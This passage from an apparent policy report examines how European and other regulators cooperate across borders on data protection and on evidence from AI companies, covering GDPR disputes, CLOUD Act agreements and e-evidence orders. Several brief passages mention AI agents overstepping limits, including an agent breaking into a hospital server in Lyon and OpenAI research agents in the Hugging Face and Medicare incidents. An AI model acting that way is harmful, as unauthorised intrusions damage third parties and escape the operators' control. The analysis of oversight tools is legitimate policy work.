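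Such votes are rare. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Other authorities had raised 289 formal objections, 101 of them from German authorities, and the Board had made nine binding decisions to settle disputes. The success of negotiations seems to depend on who objects. Authorities reached agreement on all the Polish objections but only 15% of the German ones.

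Article 66 lets an authority act alone in urgent cases, on its own territory and for up to three months. By late 2023 authorities in Germany, Finland, Italy, Norway and Spain had done so. An authority that wants lasting measures must ask the Board, and two had asked. The Board agreed once, after Norway temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at people by tracking what they do online. Norway imposed the ban in the summer of 2023 and is a small market for Meta, but in October the Board instructed Ireland to impose final measures covering the whole European Economic Area. Article 66 would probably be the most useful GDPR tool for a host authority after an agent incident, because the authority can act within days and then ask for the same measure everywhere.

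Article 62 also provides for joint operations, in which officials from several countries investigate together. The host authority can give visiting officials investigative powers, which they use in the presence of its own staff. Joint operations resemble the ECB's mixed inspection teams, but authorities started only five in more than five years, with participants from seven countries. The authorities told the Commission that national procedures differed too much and that the rules for joint operations were unclear.

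Supervisory authorities prefer to send each other requests for help rather than run joint operations. The Commission counted around 12,300 informal requests and almost 1,000 formal ones, which carry a deadline and a duty to answer. The pattern continued in 2025, when authorities made 4,200 voluntary requests and 376 formal ones, according to the Board's annual report, EDPB (2026). Joint operations require two legal systems to work together in the middle of an inquiry, which makes them attractive but also causes them to fail.

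### WhatsApp, from inquiry to fine

The WhatsApp case was the first in which the Board's intervention greatly increased a fine. On 10 December 2018 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp, owned by Meta (then called Facebook), told people clearly enough how it used their data. Complaints had come from users and from people who had never used WhatsApp but whose phone numbers were in their friends' address books. The German federal authority had also asked Ireland for help.

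The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) describes Ireland's investigation of WhatsApp. An Irish investigator spent nine months on the facts and delivered a final report in September 2019. A separate decision-maker then took almost 15 months to prepare a draft decision, which Ireland sent to the other authorities on 24 December 2020. According to the draft, WhatsApp had given its users 59% of the information the law required and non-users none of it. The decision-maker considered this negligent and proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

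Eight authorities from seven countries objected, and several criticized the fine. The German federal authority called it "hardly noticeable" for a company that could pay several such fines before its profitability fell by one percentage point. It also noted that 326 million users and 125 million non-users were affected. Poland wanted one figure instead of a range, and suspected that Ireland had modelled the range on a French fine against Google in 2019. Hungary and Italy thought WhatsApp had acted knowingly, and Italy cited an earlier Dutch inquiry that had concluded that non-users' phone numbers were personal data.

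The Irish authority replied that none of the objections to the size of the fine met the GDPR's standard. It said it had compared its range with the French fine only afterwards, as a check. In its view, a company's turnover set the maximum fine but should not determine the actual one, and the German test of how much a fine hurts came from German law. It also declined to count the Dutch inquiry against WhatsApp, because doing so would make the decision harder to defend in an Irish court.

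Ireland suggested compromises in April 2021, but none satisfied everyone, and in June it referred the dispute to the Board. On 28 July the Board told Ireland to reconsider the fine so that it reflected all of WhatsApp's infringements, because the Irish draft had counted only the gravest. The Board also found infringements that the draft had missed. The Board did not set an amount, and Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

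Ireland took 745 days to produce its draft, far longer than the 216 days of objections, attempted compromises and Board decision-making that followed. The Board needed only 44 of those days once it had a complete file. Most of the case therefore passed before any other authority could formally comment on a conclusion.

In the WhatsApp dispute, the authorities argued mostly about law, because everyone could read the company's privacy notices. An agent incident would be harder to handle this way, because the other authorities would depend on the lead authority for the logs and could find it difficult to write a reasoned objection about a record the lead had never requested.

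### Meta's fines before and after

The WhatsApp pattern recurred in 2022 and 2023. In December 2022 the Board ruled on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where the main question was whether a user's contract with the company could give it a legal basis for using personal data. Ireland had thought it could, but the Board disagreed in all three cases. In April 2023 the Board ruled on Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland had intended to order Meta to stop the transfers but considered an additional fine disproportionate.

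| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, privacy notices (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (2022) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| WhatsApp, service improvement (2023) | None | €5.5 million |
| Facebook, transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Across the five cases, the Irish drafts add up to at most €109 million and the final fines to about €1.8 billion, almost 17 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ireland, because the Board usually found more infringements than the drafts had, which justifies larger fines. But the extra infringements are unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially in the transfer case, where the two sides disagreed more about the penalty than about the offence. Ireland also fined Meta €405 million in 2022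 over children's data on Instagram, after another Board decision.

### Can the Board order a wider investigation?

In its three decisions of December 2022, the Board also objected that Ireland had investigated too little. The complaints dated from 2018, when people in Austria, Belgium and Germany challenged how the three services used their data for advertising, according to McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*. The Board told Ireland to open new investigations into matters it had left out, including whether WhatsApp processed sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and then to write new drafts.

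The Irish authority refused and asked the EU's General Court to annul those instructions. It said in a statement that the Board had no "general supervision role akin to national courts", as quoted in *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The practical worry is that if an authority's counterparts in other countries can decide what it investigates, they can also decide how it spends its staff and money.

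On 29 January 2025, the General Court ruled against the Irish data protection authority in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*. The Irish authority had argued that an objection could only concern what was in the draft decision. The court held that an objection can also concern something missing from the draft, if the gap makes it impossible to know whether the company broke the law. The Irish authority had also argued that a lead authority has only one month to issue its final decision after the Board rules, which is too short for a new investigation. The court read this deadline as applying only when a final decision can follow at once. Otherwise, the lead authority can decide the part that is ready and continue investigating the rest.

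Ireland also relied on the rule that an authority investigates a complaint to the extent appropriate, and argued that only national courts could review how far it chose to investigate. The court replied that in a cross-border case the other authorities share in deciding what is appropriate. It also found nothing unusual in returning a case to the investigation stage, since the French authority had once voluntarily reopened an investigation after objections.

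The judges ruled that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation but not to how the lead authority conducts it. In an agent case, a host authority could therefore make the lead authority examine whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, a question OpenAI excluded from the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. It could not tell the lead authority which logs to demand or which engineers to interview. A reluctant lead authority could still satisfy such an order with a superficial inquiry, and the others would have to object again to its next draft decision.

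The judgment took two years, and it would not have made sense to start the new investigations while Ireland was contesting them. The Board's annual report lists the case as closed.

### Companies can challenge the Board directly

WhatsApp had meanwhile tried to overturn the Board's 2021 decision. The General Court refused to hear the case in December 2022 because it regarded that decision as an intermediate step, and told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling. According to the CJEU's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision finally settled the disputed points and left the Irish authority no discretion over them, so it affected WhatsApp directly.

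The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules, more than seven years after the inquiry opened. When the EDPB published its annual report, seven other challenges to its decisions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok were still open.

The ruling is fair to companies, which could otherwise be left without any court review of the findings that mattered most. It also means that a company can contest one fine in two courts, challenging the Board's findings in Luxembourg and the rest of the decision in Dublin. Banking avoids this where the ECB takes the final decision, because only the EU courts review it, as the Berlusconi case established.

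### Ireland's record

Critics of the Irish authority say that it is slow and soft on companies based in Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The GDPR had taken effect only three years earlier, so few long inquiries could have finished. The complaint about Facebook's advertising is better evidence of delay. An Austrian filed it in May 2018, Ireland circulated a draft decision in October 2021, and the final decision came at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years after the filing.

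Ireland's defenders can point to the Commission's finding that the median complaint there took three months from receipt to closure, among the fastest of any country, compared with up to 12 months elsewhere. Ireland had also imposed €2.8 billion of the €4.2 billion in fines that all authorities had issued by late 2023. Across Europe, an average of only 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*.

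Ireland's two best figures are weak evidence against the criticism. The median covers every complaint, so it mostly reflects thousands of small ones rather than the handful of inquiries into the largest companies. About €2.6 billion of the €2.8 billion in fines came from seven cases that the Board decided: the five in the table, the Instagram case about children and one against TikTok. Some of those fines would have been a small fraction of their size if Ireland's position had prevailed.

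Eight of the nine disputes that the Board had settled by then concerned Irish drafts. This is partly because of where very large companies are based, which makes the Irish authority the lead in most cases against them. A French or Dutch lead might have fared no better. But all nine decisions instructed the lead authority to change its draft, so the Board never fully sided with Ireland.

The strongest part of the Irish defence is procedural. WhatsApp made five rounds of formal submissions before the Board ruled, commenting on the draft inquiry report, two preliminary drafts, one group of objections and everything that Ireland sent to the Board. These rounds took months, but a regulator that skips them risks losing in court, and companies with billions at stake do sue. Unlike the authorities that objected, the Irish authority was accountable to Irish judges for every step. The critics have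 a stronger case about leniency than about delay, since some of the delay would have occurred under any careful lead authority.

Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that 2025 was the second year in a row in which the Board issued no binding decision to settle a dispute, although the number of new cross-border cases rose from 350 to 414. The Board takes this as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland's four fines in 2025 came to €531 million, nearly half of the total for all authorities, and went through without a vote. The simplest explanation is that Ireland has learned what the other authorities will accept and proposes it from the start. If so, the disputes were useful, even though each was slow and most of the results are still in court.

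### ChatGPT and Grok

The first important AI case fell outside the one-stop-shop. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority to consult. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

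One host authority, acting alone, obtained changes from OpenAI within a month. Britain's Ofcom has fined 4chan repeatedly but has obtained nothing from it in more than a year. The main difference between the two cases is that OpenAI wanted customers in Italy.

Other European authorities also began to look into ChatGPT, and in April 2023 the Board set up a task force through which they exchanged information and drafted a common questionnaire. Each authority kept its own powers and ran its own inquiry, whereas Canada's privacy regulators were conducting a joint investigation at the same time. In 2025 the Board widened the task force's scope from ChatGPT to generative AI generally. The task force deals with companies that have no establishment in Europe and coordinates what authorities tell the public.

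OpenAI made its Dublin company its European establishment in February 2024, and Ireland became its lead authority. Italy's Garante kept the older cases, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, though the Garante's 2023 order had already changed how ChatGPT worked.

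An agent incident might not fit the one-stop-shop either. If an experimental agent that OpenAI runs from San Francisco breaks into a server in Lyon, the decisions about that agent were probably made in San Francisco. Under the Board's 2024 opinion, OpenAI would then have no lead authority for the incident. The GDPR might not apply at all. Outside the work of a company's European offices, it applies only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and a research agent looking for statistics does neither in any obvious way. The GDPR also protects only personal data, and by OpenAI's account the agent in the Australian Medicare portal took none.

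The one-stop-shop did apply to Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. In February 2026 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether X had broken the GDPR. The authority acts for all the participating countries, which spares X as many as 30 separate privacy inquiries in Europe.

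X still faces several other investigations. Paris prosecutors, whom the one-stop-shop does not bind, had opened a criminal investigation and searched X's French offices that month. They suspect that the controversy may have been a way to raise the companies' value before a stock listing, according to the OECD's *French Prosecutors Investigate AI-Generated Deepfake Scandal Involving Elon Musk's Companies*, an entry that software wrote from news reports. Britain left the one-stop-shop with Brexit, and Ofcom and the British data protection authority each opened an investigation. The European Commission had also opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

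X could therefore receive requests for the same records from at least five authorities, each applying a different law. A one-stop-shop merges inquiries under one law, but an AI incident can break several laws at once. Agent incidents would also fall under the AI Act, which gives the AI Office its own powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

### The procedural regulation of 2025

In its contribution to a review of the GDPR, the Board acknowledged that cooperation had met several challenges (EDPB, 2023). The Commission proposed a remedy the same year, and the EU adopted it on 26 November 2025 as Regulation 2025/2518. The regulation sets common rules for the stage before a draft decision and does not change how power is divided between the lead authority and the other authorities.

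The main change is a deadline for the draft. *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a briefing from the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that the lead authority will have 15 months from the confirmation that it is competent, and up to 12 more in exceptionally complex cases. Straightforward cases, such as those that resemble earlier ones, can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit, unless another authority objects within two weeks. Ireland's WhatsApp draft took about 24 months from the opening of the inquiry, so it would have missed the ordinary deadline by about nine months but met the extended one. The Facebook draft took more than 40 months from the complaint and would have missed both.

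In all but simple cases, the lead authority must also send the other authorities a summary of the key issues and let them comment before it writes the draft decision. This should prevent some disputes like those that reached the General Court, because an authority that thinks the inquiry is too narrow can say so in the first months instead of after two years. The company gets three to six weeks to answer the preliminary findings, and both sides can ask to see the file. Complaints will follow the same form in every country. The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it on, and if it has accepted the complaint, the lead authority cannot reject it as incomplete.

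The deadlines have limited force because a decision remains valid even if the authority misses them. The GDPR already lets people go to court when an authority does not act on their complaint, but a host authority whose public was harmed would still have to rely on persuasion or emergency measures under Article 66.

The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and only to complaints and inquiries that begin after that date. The first ordinary 15-month deadlines will fall in mid-2028. Ireland's Grok inquiry began more than a year before the regulation applies, so there is no fixed date by which the other authorities must see a draft.

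## Mutual legal assistance and faster ways to get evidence abroad

The GDPR gives a European authority no way to collect records from an unwilling company in California. Police in that position can use mutual legal assistance, which can get them almost any record a company holds, including records of an agent's reasoning, but often takes most of a year. Governments have therefore created faster routes, mostly since 2018. Most of these are designed for evidence in a customer's account, such as emails, so they work poorly when the developer itself runs the agent.

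### One request, desk by desk

Suppose a customer of an American AI company starts an agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server in Lyon. The police trace the intrusion to the company. They want the customer's name and instructions, along with the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The investigator in Lyon writes up the facts with a prosecutor or an investigating judge, who signs a request. The request goes to the Ministry of Justice in Paris, France's central authority for sending and receiving such requests. The ministry has it translated and sends it to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department, which handles legal requests from every country.

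A lawyer there checks the request against the treaty and American law. *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) explains that the Stored Communications Act prohibits American providers from disclosing the content of communications to a foreign government. The office therefore needs an American court order, which for content is normally a warrant. The request must show probable cause, which means facts that make it likely that this particular account contains evidence of a crime. Foreign police often don't know this standard, and the office may send the request back for more detail.

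A federal prosecutor then applies to a judge, who issues the warrant. The company's lawyers find the records and hand them over, usually to the FBI. American officials may remove material the warrant does not cover before the rest goes to Paris and finally to Lyon.

The police have to wait for the agent's instructions and reasoning, but they may get the customer's name much sooner. American law lets a company identify an account holder to a foreign government without a warrant, and many large providers do so voluntarily.

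### Ten months, and no sign of improvement

In December 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's disclosures gave the standard figure for this wait, an average of 10 months, with some requests "taking considerably longer" (quoted in R Street, 2018). The lawyer David Anderson's 2015 review of surveillance powers gave nine months as typical for a British request to the United States (*Chapter 11*), and Access Now, a digital rights group, mentions waits of years. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, assessed the whole system in 2013 and 2014 and found it too complex, lengthy and resource-intensive, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*. It considered six to 24 months normal.

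No newer average seems to be public. The best recent evidence is the Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, which says the Office of International Affairs "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and warns of longer response times for foreign partners. The document's three programme increases are for securities fraud, trade fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, and none is for this office, so an agency's usual incentive to overstate its workload when asking for money seems weaker here.

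Staff shortages have long caused delays. Stanford CIS (2015) cites the review group's finding that the office's funding had been flat or falling while requests for electronic records grew. Differences in law also cause delays, especially when an act is a crime in only one of the two countries. Outright refusal seems rarer, at least between allies. Britain made 232 requests to the United States for telephone or internet data between 2009 and 2013, and the United States formally refused none of them, according to the Home Office's *Communication data requests to the US Department of Justice* (2013). Statewatch's *EU-USA* reports that EU countries have refused some American requests over data protection, the death penalty or "fishing expeditions".

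The office can do a lot for a case that is important enough. During the hunt for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates killed two French officers to free him, it carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts. A case about an agent that copied spending statistics would not get the same attention. A company may delete its logs after 30 days, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only after 83 days. Police in such a case could lose the evidence before they started writing a request.

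### Why regulators need a different route

Mutual legal assistance treaties cover criminal matters, but most regulators investigate breaches of administrative rules. The EU-US agreement lets an administrative authority request assistance only if it is investigating with a view to prosecution or to referring the case to prosecutors. A data protection authority that expects to impose a fine does not qualify. Police cannot freely pass the evidence they obtain to regulators, because treaties usually restrict its use to the purpose stated in the request.

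American law offers one narrow alternative to mutual legal assistance. Federal courts may order a person in the United States to produce evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court held that a European Commission competition case could count. Judges can refuse, however, and they may not treat a regulator that is still gathering facts as a tribunal.

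Securities regulators solved the problem by agreeing to use their powers on one another's behalf, under a multilateral memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) opened for signature in 2002. If the French regulator needs the trading records of a broker in Singapore, it asks the Singaporean regulator, which demands them under its own law and passes them on. No court or foreign ministry needs to take part unless local law requires it.

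Signatories to the IOSCO memorandum exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006. At the end of 2024 the memorandum had 130 signatories out of 157 eligible members, and IOSCO's work plan for 2026 lists 131. The memorandum is not legally binding, so IOSCO relies on strict entry conditions. Teams of verifiers check that an applicant's national law lets it obtain the required records and share them abroad, and some countries have had to promise new legislation before they could join. Under the memorandum, a regulator may not refuse help merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country, a ground for refusal that is one of the main obstacles in criminal cases.

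An enhanced version followed in 2017. It lets regulators obtain telephone and internet records and compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC. Regulators need wider powers to join, and only 32 jurisdictions had applied by the end of 2024. In October 2024, IOSCO introduced a procedure with time limits for members that fail to help.

A memorandum among AI regulators could work the same way, but only where the developer's home authority can already compel agent records. Regulators would also need to be in the habit of using it. An IOSCO (2025) review of crypto markets found that regulators still made little use of cross-border tools for crypto firms, although they had 20 years of practice with ordinary brokers.

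### Microsoft's Dublin servers and the CLOUD Act

The first big reform began with a dispute over whether an American warrant covered emails stored abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug case. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and argued that the warrant could not reach them. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, which meant American investigators would have had to ask Ireland for help to get emails from an American company.

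Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. An AI agent developer therefore cannot put its customers' records beyond an American warrant by keeping them on foreign servers.

The act also lets the US government sign agreements with countries that respect human rights and the rule of law, so that police there can send orders directly to American providers. Salgado (2025) told Congress in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* that these agreements lift the ban on disclosure conditionally, one country at a time. An order must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The agreements remove the legal barrier to disclosure but do not force companies to comply.

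Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in 2024. These were still the only two agreements in June 2025, when Deedman and Propp were writing, and talks with Canada and the EU had already been long.

Britain has used its agreement with the United States heavily. In the first two years it sent 20,142 requests to American companies, about 27 a day, while the United States sent 63 to British ones, according to a Justice Department report analysed in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025). Britain credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024. The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies* explains that requests go through a Home Office unit on the British side and the Office of International Affairs on the American side.

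However, only 37 of the British requests were production orders for stored data to use as evidence. The other 20,105 came under the Investigatory Powers Act, and most were interception warrants. Salgado, who used to handle such requests for Google, points out that treaties never covered wiretaps, so the agreement has hardly reduced the Justice Department's workload, and Britain still uses mutual legal assistance as often as before. Deedman and Propp add that a British interception warrant can also cover stored messages. But British prosecutors generally cannot use intercepted material in court, which probably explains why they still send formal requests. The agreement has given Britain a fast way to get intelligence, but its value for getting evidence is largely untested.

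### Freezing the data first

A slow request for evidence does less harm if the records still exist when it is granted. Under the 2001 Budapest Convention, which has about 80 parties, including the United States and Australia, each country keeps a contact point open day and night. A foreign authority can ask it to have specific data preserved at short notice, before making a formal request for the data. The data must be kept for at least 60 days, and for as long as the country holding it is considering the formal request. Countries generally cannot refuse to preserve data because the act is not a crime in both places, though some have reserved the right to do so in certain cases.

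Preservation suits agent incidents better than any of the other criminal tools because it covers any stored computer data, not just a customer's messages. Lyon could ask for a freeze on the agent's transcript, the system logs and perhaps even the copy of the model. However, preservation doesn't let the police read the data, and the request has to identify the data. Police who know only that "an AI company's agent" was involved may not be able to do that.

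The convention's second protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, is meant to speed up disclosure. It lets police ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information, such as the name and address behind an account. When one government enforces another's order, the protocol sets a deadline of 20 days for subscriber information and 45 days for traffic data, counted from when the provider receives the order. It offers a faster route to content only in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan were the first to ratify, in 2023, and others have been slow to follow.

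The United Nations adopted a separate cybercrime convention in December 2024, after a proposal from Russia. It provides for rapid preservation, a round-the-clock network and help with electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. More than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026, and the convention takes effect only after 40 of them ratify it. Its main attraction is that it could connect countries outside the Budapest system, such as China. Human rights groups and technology companies object that its safeguards depend too much on each country's own law.

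### Ten days or eight hours in the EU

The EU has gone furthest. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to send a binding order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another (Judge-Raza, 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, lists two such orders, the European Production Order, which requires the provider to hand over data, and the European Preservation Order, which requires it to keep them. A provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency (Handsche, 2026, *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*).

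Authorities can order subscriber data for any crime. Traffic and content data require a judge's approval and, in most cases, a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Attacks on computer systems qualify whatever the maximum sentence, so the hospital break-in would qualify. American companies that serve Europeans must name a contact in the EU. Many will choose Dublin, which should give Ireland a central role, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026).

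The system is still incomplete. Portugal published its law only on 20 August, two days after the rules took effect. It gives providers six months to name a contact and allows fines of up to 2% of global turnover, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Eurojust has opened a hub that helps authorities draft orders and avoid conflicts between them. Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* already listed the volume of requests among the main obstacles, and an easier procedure will probably increase that volume.

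American law remains the greater difficulty because the Stored Communications Act may prohibit an American provider in Dublin from complying with a French order for message content, even though the order binds it. The provider can raise the conflict, and a court in the issuing country then weighs the two laws. Until the EU has its own agreement with the United States, French police who want content from an American company could still have to wait for mutual legal assistance.

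### Joint investigation teams

Prosecutors can also avoid formal requests by forming a joint investigation team, in which police, prosecutors and judges from two or more countries sign an agreement to investigate one case together for a fixed period. Eurojust helps to set up the teams and pays some of their costs.

Members of a joint investigation team can share evidence directly. If the French members need a search in the Netherlands, their Dutch colleagues arrange it under Dutch law as they would for a domestic case. Visiting members can normally attend searches and interviews. In 2020 a French and Dutch team worked this way against EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. French investigators had gained access to its servers in France, and the team passed on the messages, which contributed to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide. Teams can also include countries outside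 the EU. Australia, Malaysia and Ukraine worked with the Netherlands and Belgium to investigate the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014.

Eurojust supports well over 200 joint investigation teams a year, while privacy authorities have hardly used the GDPR's joint operations. Money and a settled legal framework probably explain much of the difference. But a team can collect only the evidence its members can reach. In the Lyon hospital example, a French and Irish team could question the company's Dublin staff, but it would need an American member or a formal request to get logs that only the California office controls. Like the other criminal tools, a joint investigation team also requires a suspected crime.

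### Objections to direct access

Mutual legal assistance is slow, but it lets authorities in the country that holds the data examine a foreign request before anyone discloses anything. The faster routes reduce this scrutiny. Alexandersson (2026), in *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata*, objects that Swedish companies must now carry out other countries' orders, for some data even when the act under investigation is legal in Sweden, and that the Swedish authorities often receive no notice. He thinks it naive to assume that every EU country respects the rule of law.

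Supporters can answer that a judge in the issuing country has to approve orders for content, and that the host country is generally notified of such orders when the case or the person concerned has a strong link outside the issuing country. The host country then has ten days to refuse on grounds such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. This argument is good for content but weaker for account data, where the company may be the only check. The company sees a short certificate instead of the case file and risks a fine if it wrongly refuses.

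Others object on grounds of sovereignty. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a Canadian critique, treats the British figures as the clearest evidence of how direct access works, and they do show that the system is used mostly for interception. Salgado replies that the 63 American requests to Britain should calm fears that these agreements expand American surveillance. That number is reassuring only about the agreement, because it excludes the warrants that American authorities serve on American companies for data stored abroad, which need no agreement. A provider can ask a court to cancel such a warrant if it conflicts with foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement, as CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* notes.

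Britain's dispute with Apple has done the most damage to trust. In early 2025 the press reported a secret British order that would have required Apple to be able to unlock encrypted iCloud data, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain would drop the demand (Defense One, 2025). Britain then tried again with an order limited to British users (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). Apple went back to court, though Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, found the nature of its new claim unclear. In November 2026 the Home Office had to confirm that it had served Apple with an encryption-related notice, because a tribunal rejected its bid for secrecy (Levytam, 2026, *UK Tribunal Forces Government to Acknowledge Apple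 iCloud Encryption Order*).

The Justice Department says such an order comes from British law, not from the CLOUD Act agreement. That is legally correct, since agreements under the act may not oblige companies to decrypt data. But Congress had hoped that easier access would discourage other countries from making demands like this one, and it did not discourage Britain. Salgado wants to keep the agreements but have future ones forbid such demands.

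### Which tools reach an agent's reasoning

Whether the fast tools reach an agent's records depends mainly on who ran the agent. When a customer runs it, the prompts, outputs and tool calls are data that the developer processes for a user, much like stored emails, so the tools probably reach them. Whether they reach the agent's reasoning is less certain, because some developers keep it from customers and could argue that it belongs to their own system. When a developer runs the agent for its own research, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, there is no customer, and the records are the company's own files.

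| Tool | Time | Customer's agent | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | About 10 months | Yes | Yes |
| CLOUD Act agreement | No published average | Probably, unless it targets an American | Probably not |
| Budapest preservation | Short notice | Freezes records only | Freezes records only |
| Budapest second protocol | 20 to 45 days, once in force | Account and traffic data, except in emergencies | Probably not |
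| EU production order | 10 days or 8 hours | Probably, but American law may block it | Probably not |
| Joint investigation team | Immediate sharing | What a member country can collect | What a member country can collect |

Australia has a CLOUD Act agreement, but its police could not use it to target OpenAI's own records, because the act does not let foreign police target Americans and counts a company incorporated in the United States as one. The EU regulation also has limited reach, covering only communication services and services that store data for their users. A cloud company that hosts an agent would usually fall within it, and a chatbot that saves conversations might, but a laboratory's internal test would not. Orders under the regulation should normally go first to the business that controls the data, unless that would harm the investigation. In the freight case, that business would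 be the freight firm.

The American ban on disclosure protects customers' communications, so it should not apply to internal research logs either. OpenAI could therefore lawfully have given Australia much of the Medicare agent's transcript without a treaty, after removing anything confidential to others. If OpenAI declined, Australia's only way to compel disclosure of the records in California would be a request to Washington.

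## Joint investigations by privacy regulators: ChatGPT, 23andMe and Clearview

Privacy regulators from different countries, or different parts of one country, have jointly investigated several American companies by asking them for records directly. None of the regulators had powers in the United States, so all were host authorities. They shared evidence and agreed on most of the facts, but each had to apply its own law and impose its own penalties.

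### Four Canadian offices and one report on ChatGPT

Canada has a federal privacy law for businesses, and Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each have their own law and regulator. In April 2023 the federal regulator opened an investigation into a complaint that OpenAI had collected and used someone's personal information without consent. In May it closed that complaint, and all four regulators opened investigations on their own initiative and agreed to run them together. They did so to pool their expertise and avoid duplicate work for themselves and OpenAI, according to the report they issued on 6 May 2026 (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01*, 2026).

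The four offices gathered their evidence together. OpenAI's lawyers sent long written submissions, and investigators interviewed several of the company's employees in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec. From November 2023 to May 2024, they also tested the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the federal office's laboratory, so the provinces did not need their own. The investigators created accounts, exported their data and tried to find out whom ChatGPT would treat as a public figure. The four offices then sent OpenAI a single preliminary report and met the company several times to discuss it.

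The laboratory could show only what an ordinary user sees. For almost everything else the offices depended on OpenAI, and the evidence was sometimes insufficient. OpenAI told them that it regularly reviewed how long it kept training data, but it did not supply internal policies to support this. The offices also could not judge how well OpenAI handled public figures' requests to delete information.

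OpenAI contested the offices' jurisdiction. It argued that it had no staff or establishment in Canada before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Canadian law could not cover the earlier training. The offices replied that OpenAI had trained its models partly on Canadians' personal information, had kept the data, and had done both to sell a service that Canadians now pay for. OpenAI also argued that the British Columbian and federal offices could not both have jurisdiction over the same conduct. British Columbia's office answered that the two laws are meant to work together, and cited a recent ruling in its favour by the province's Court of Appeal in a case about Clearview.

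The four offices agreed that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information. More than 99% of the data for the models' first stage of training came from publicly accessible web pages, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and where children post. The offices also agreed that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent or, in Quebec's terms, could not show that it had informed people properly. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without finishing a policy on how long to keep personal information or testing how accurate the models were about individuals.

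When the report came out, the models it described were no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024, two months after the laboratory tests ended, and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5, but the offices had not tested it or any other newer model.

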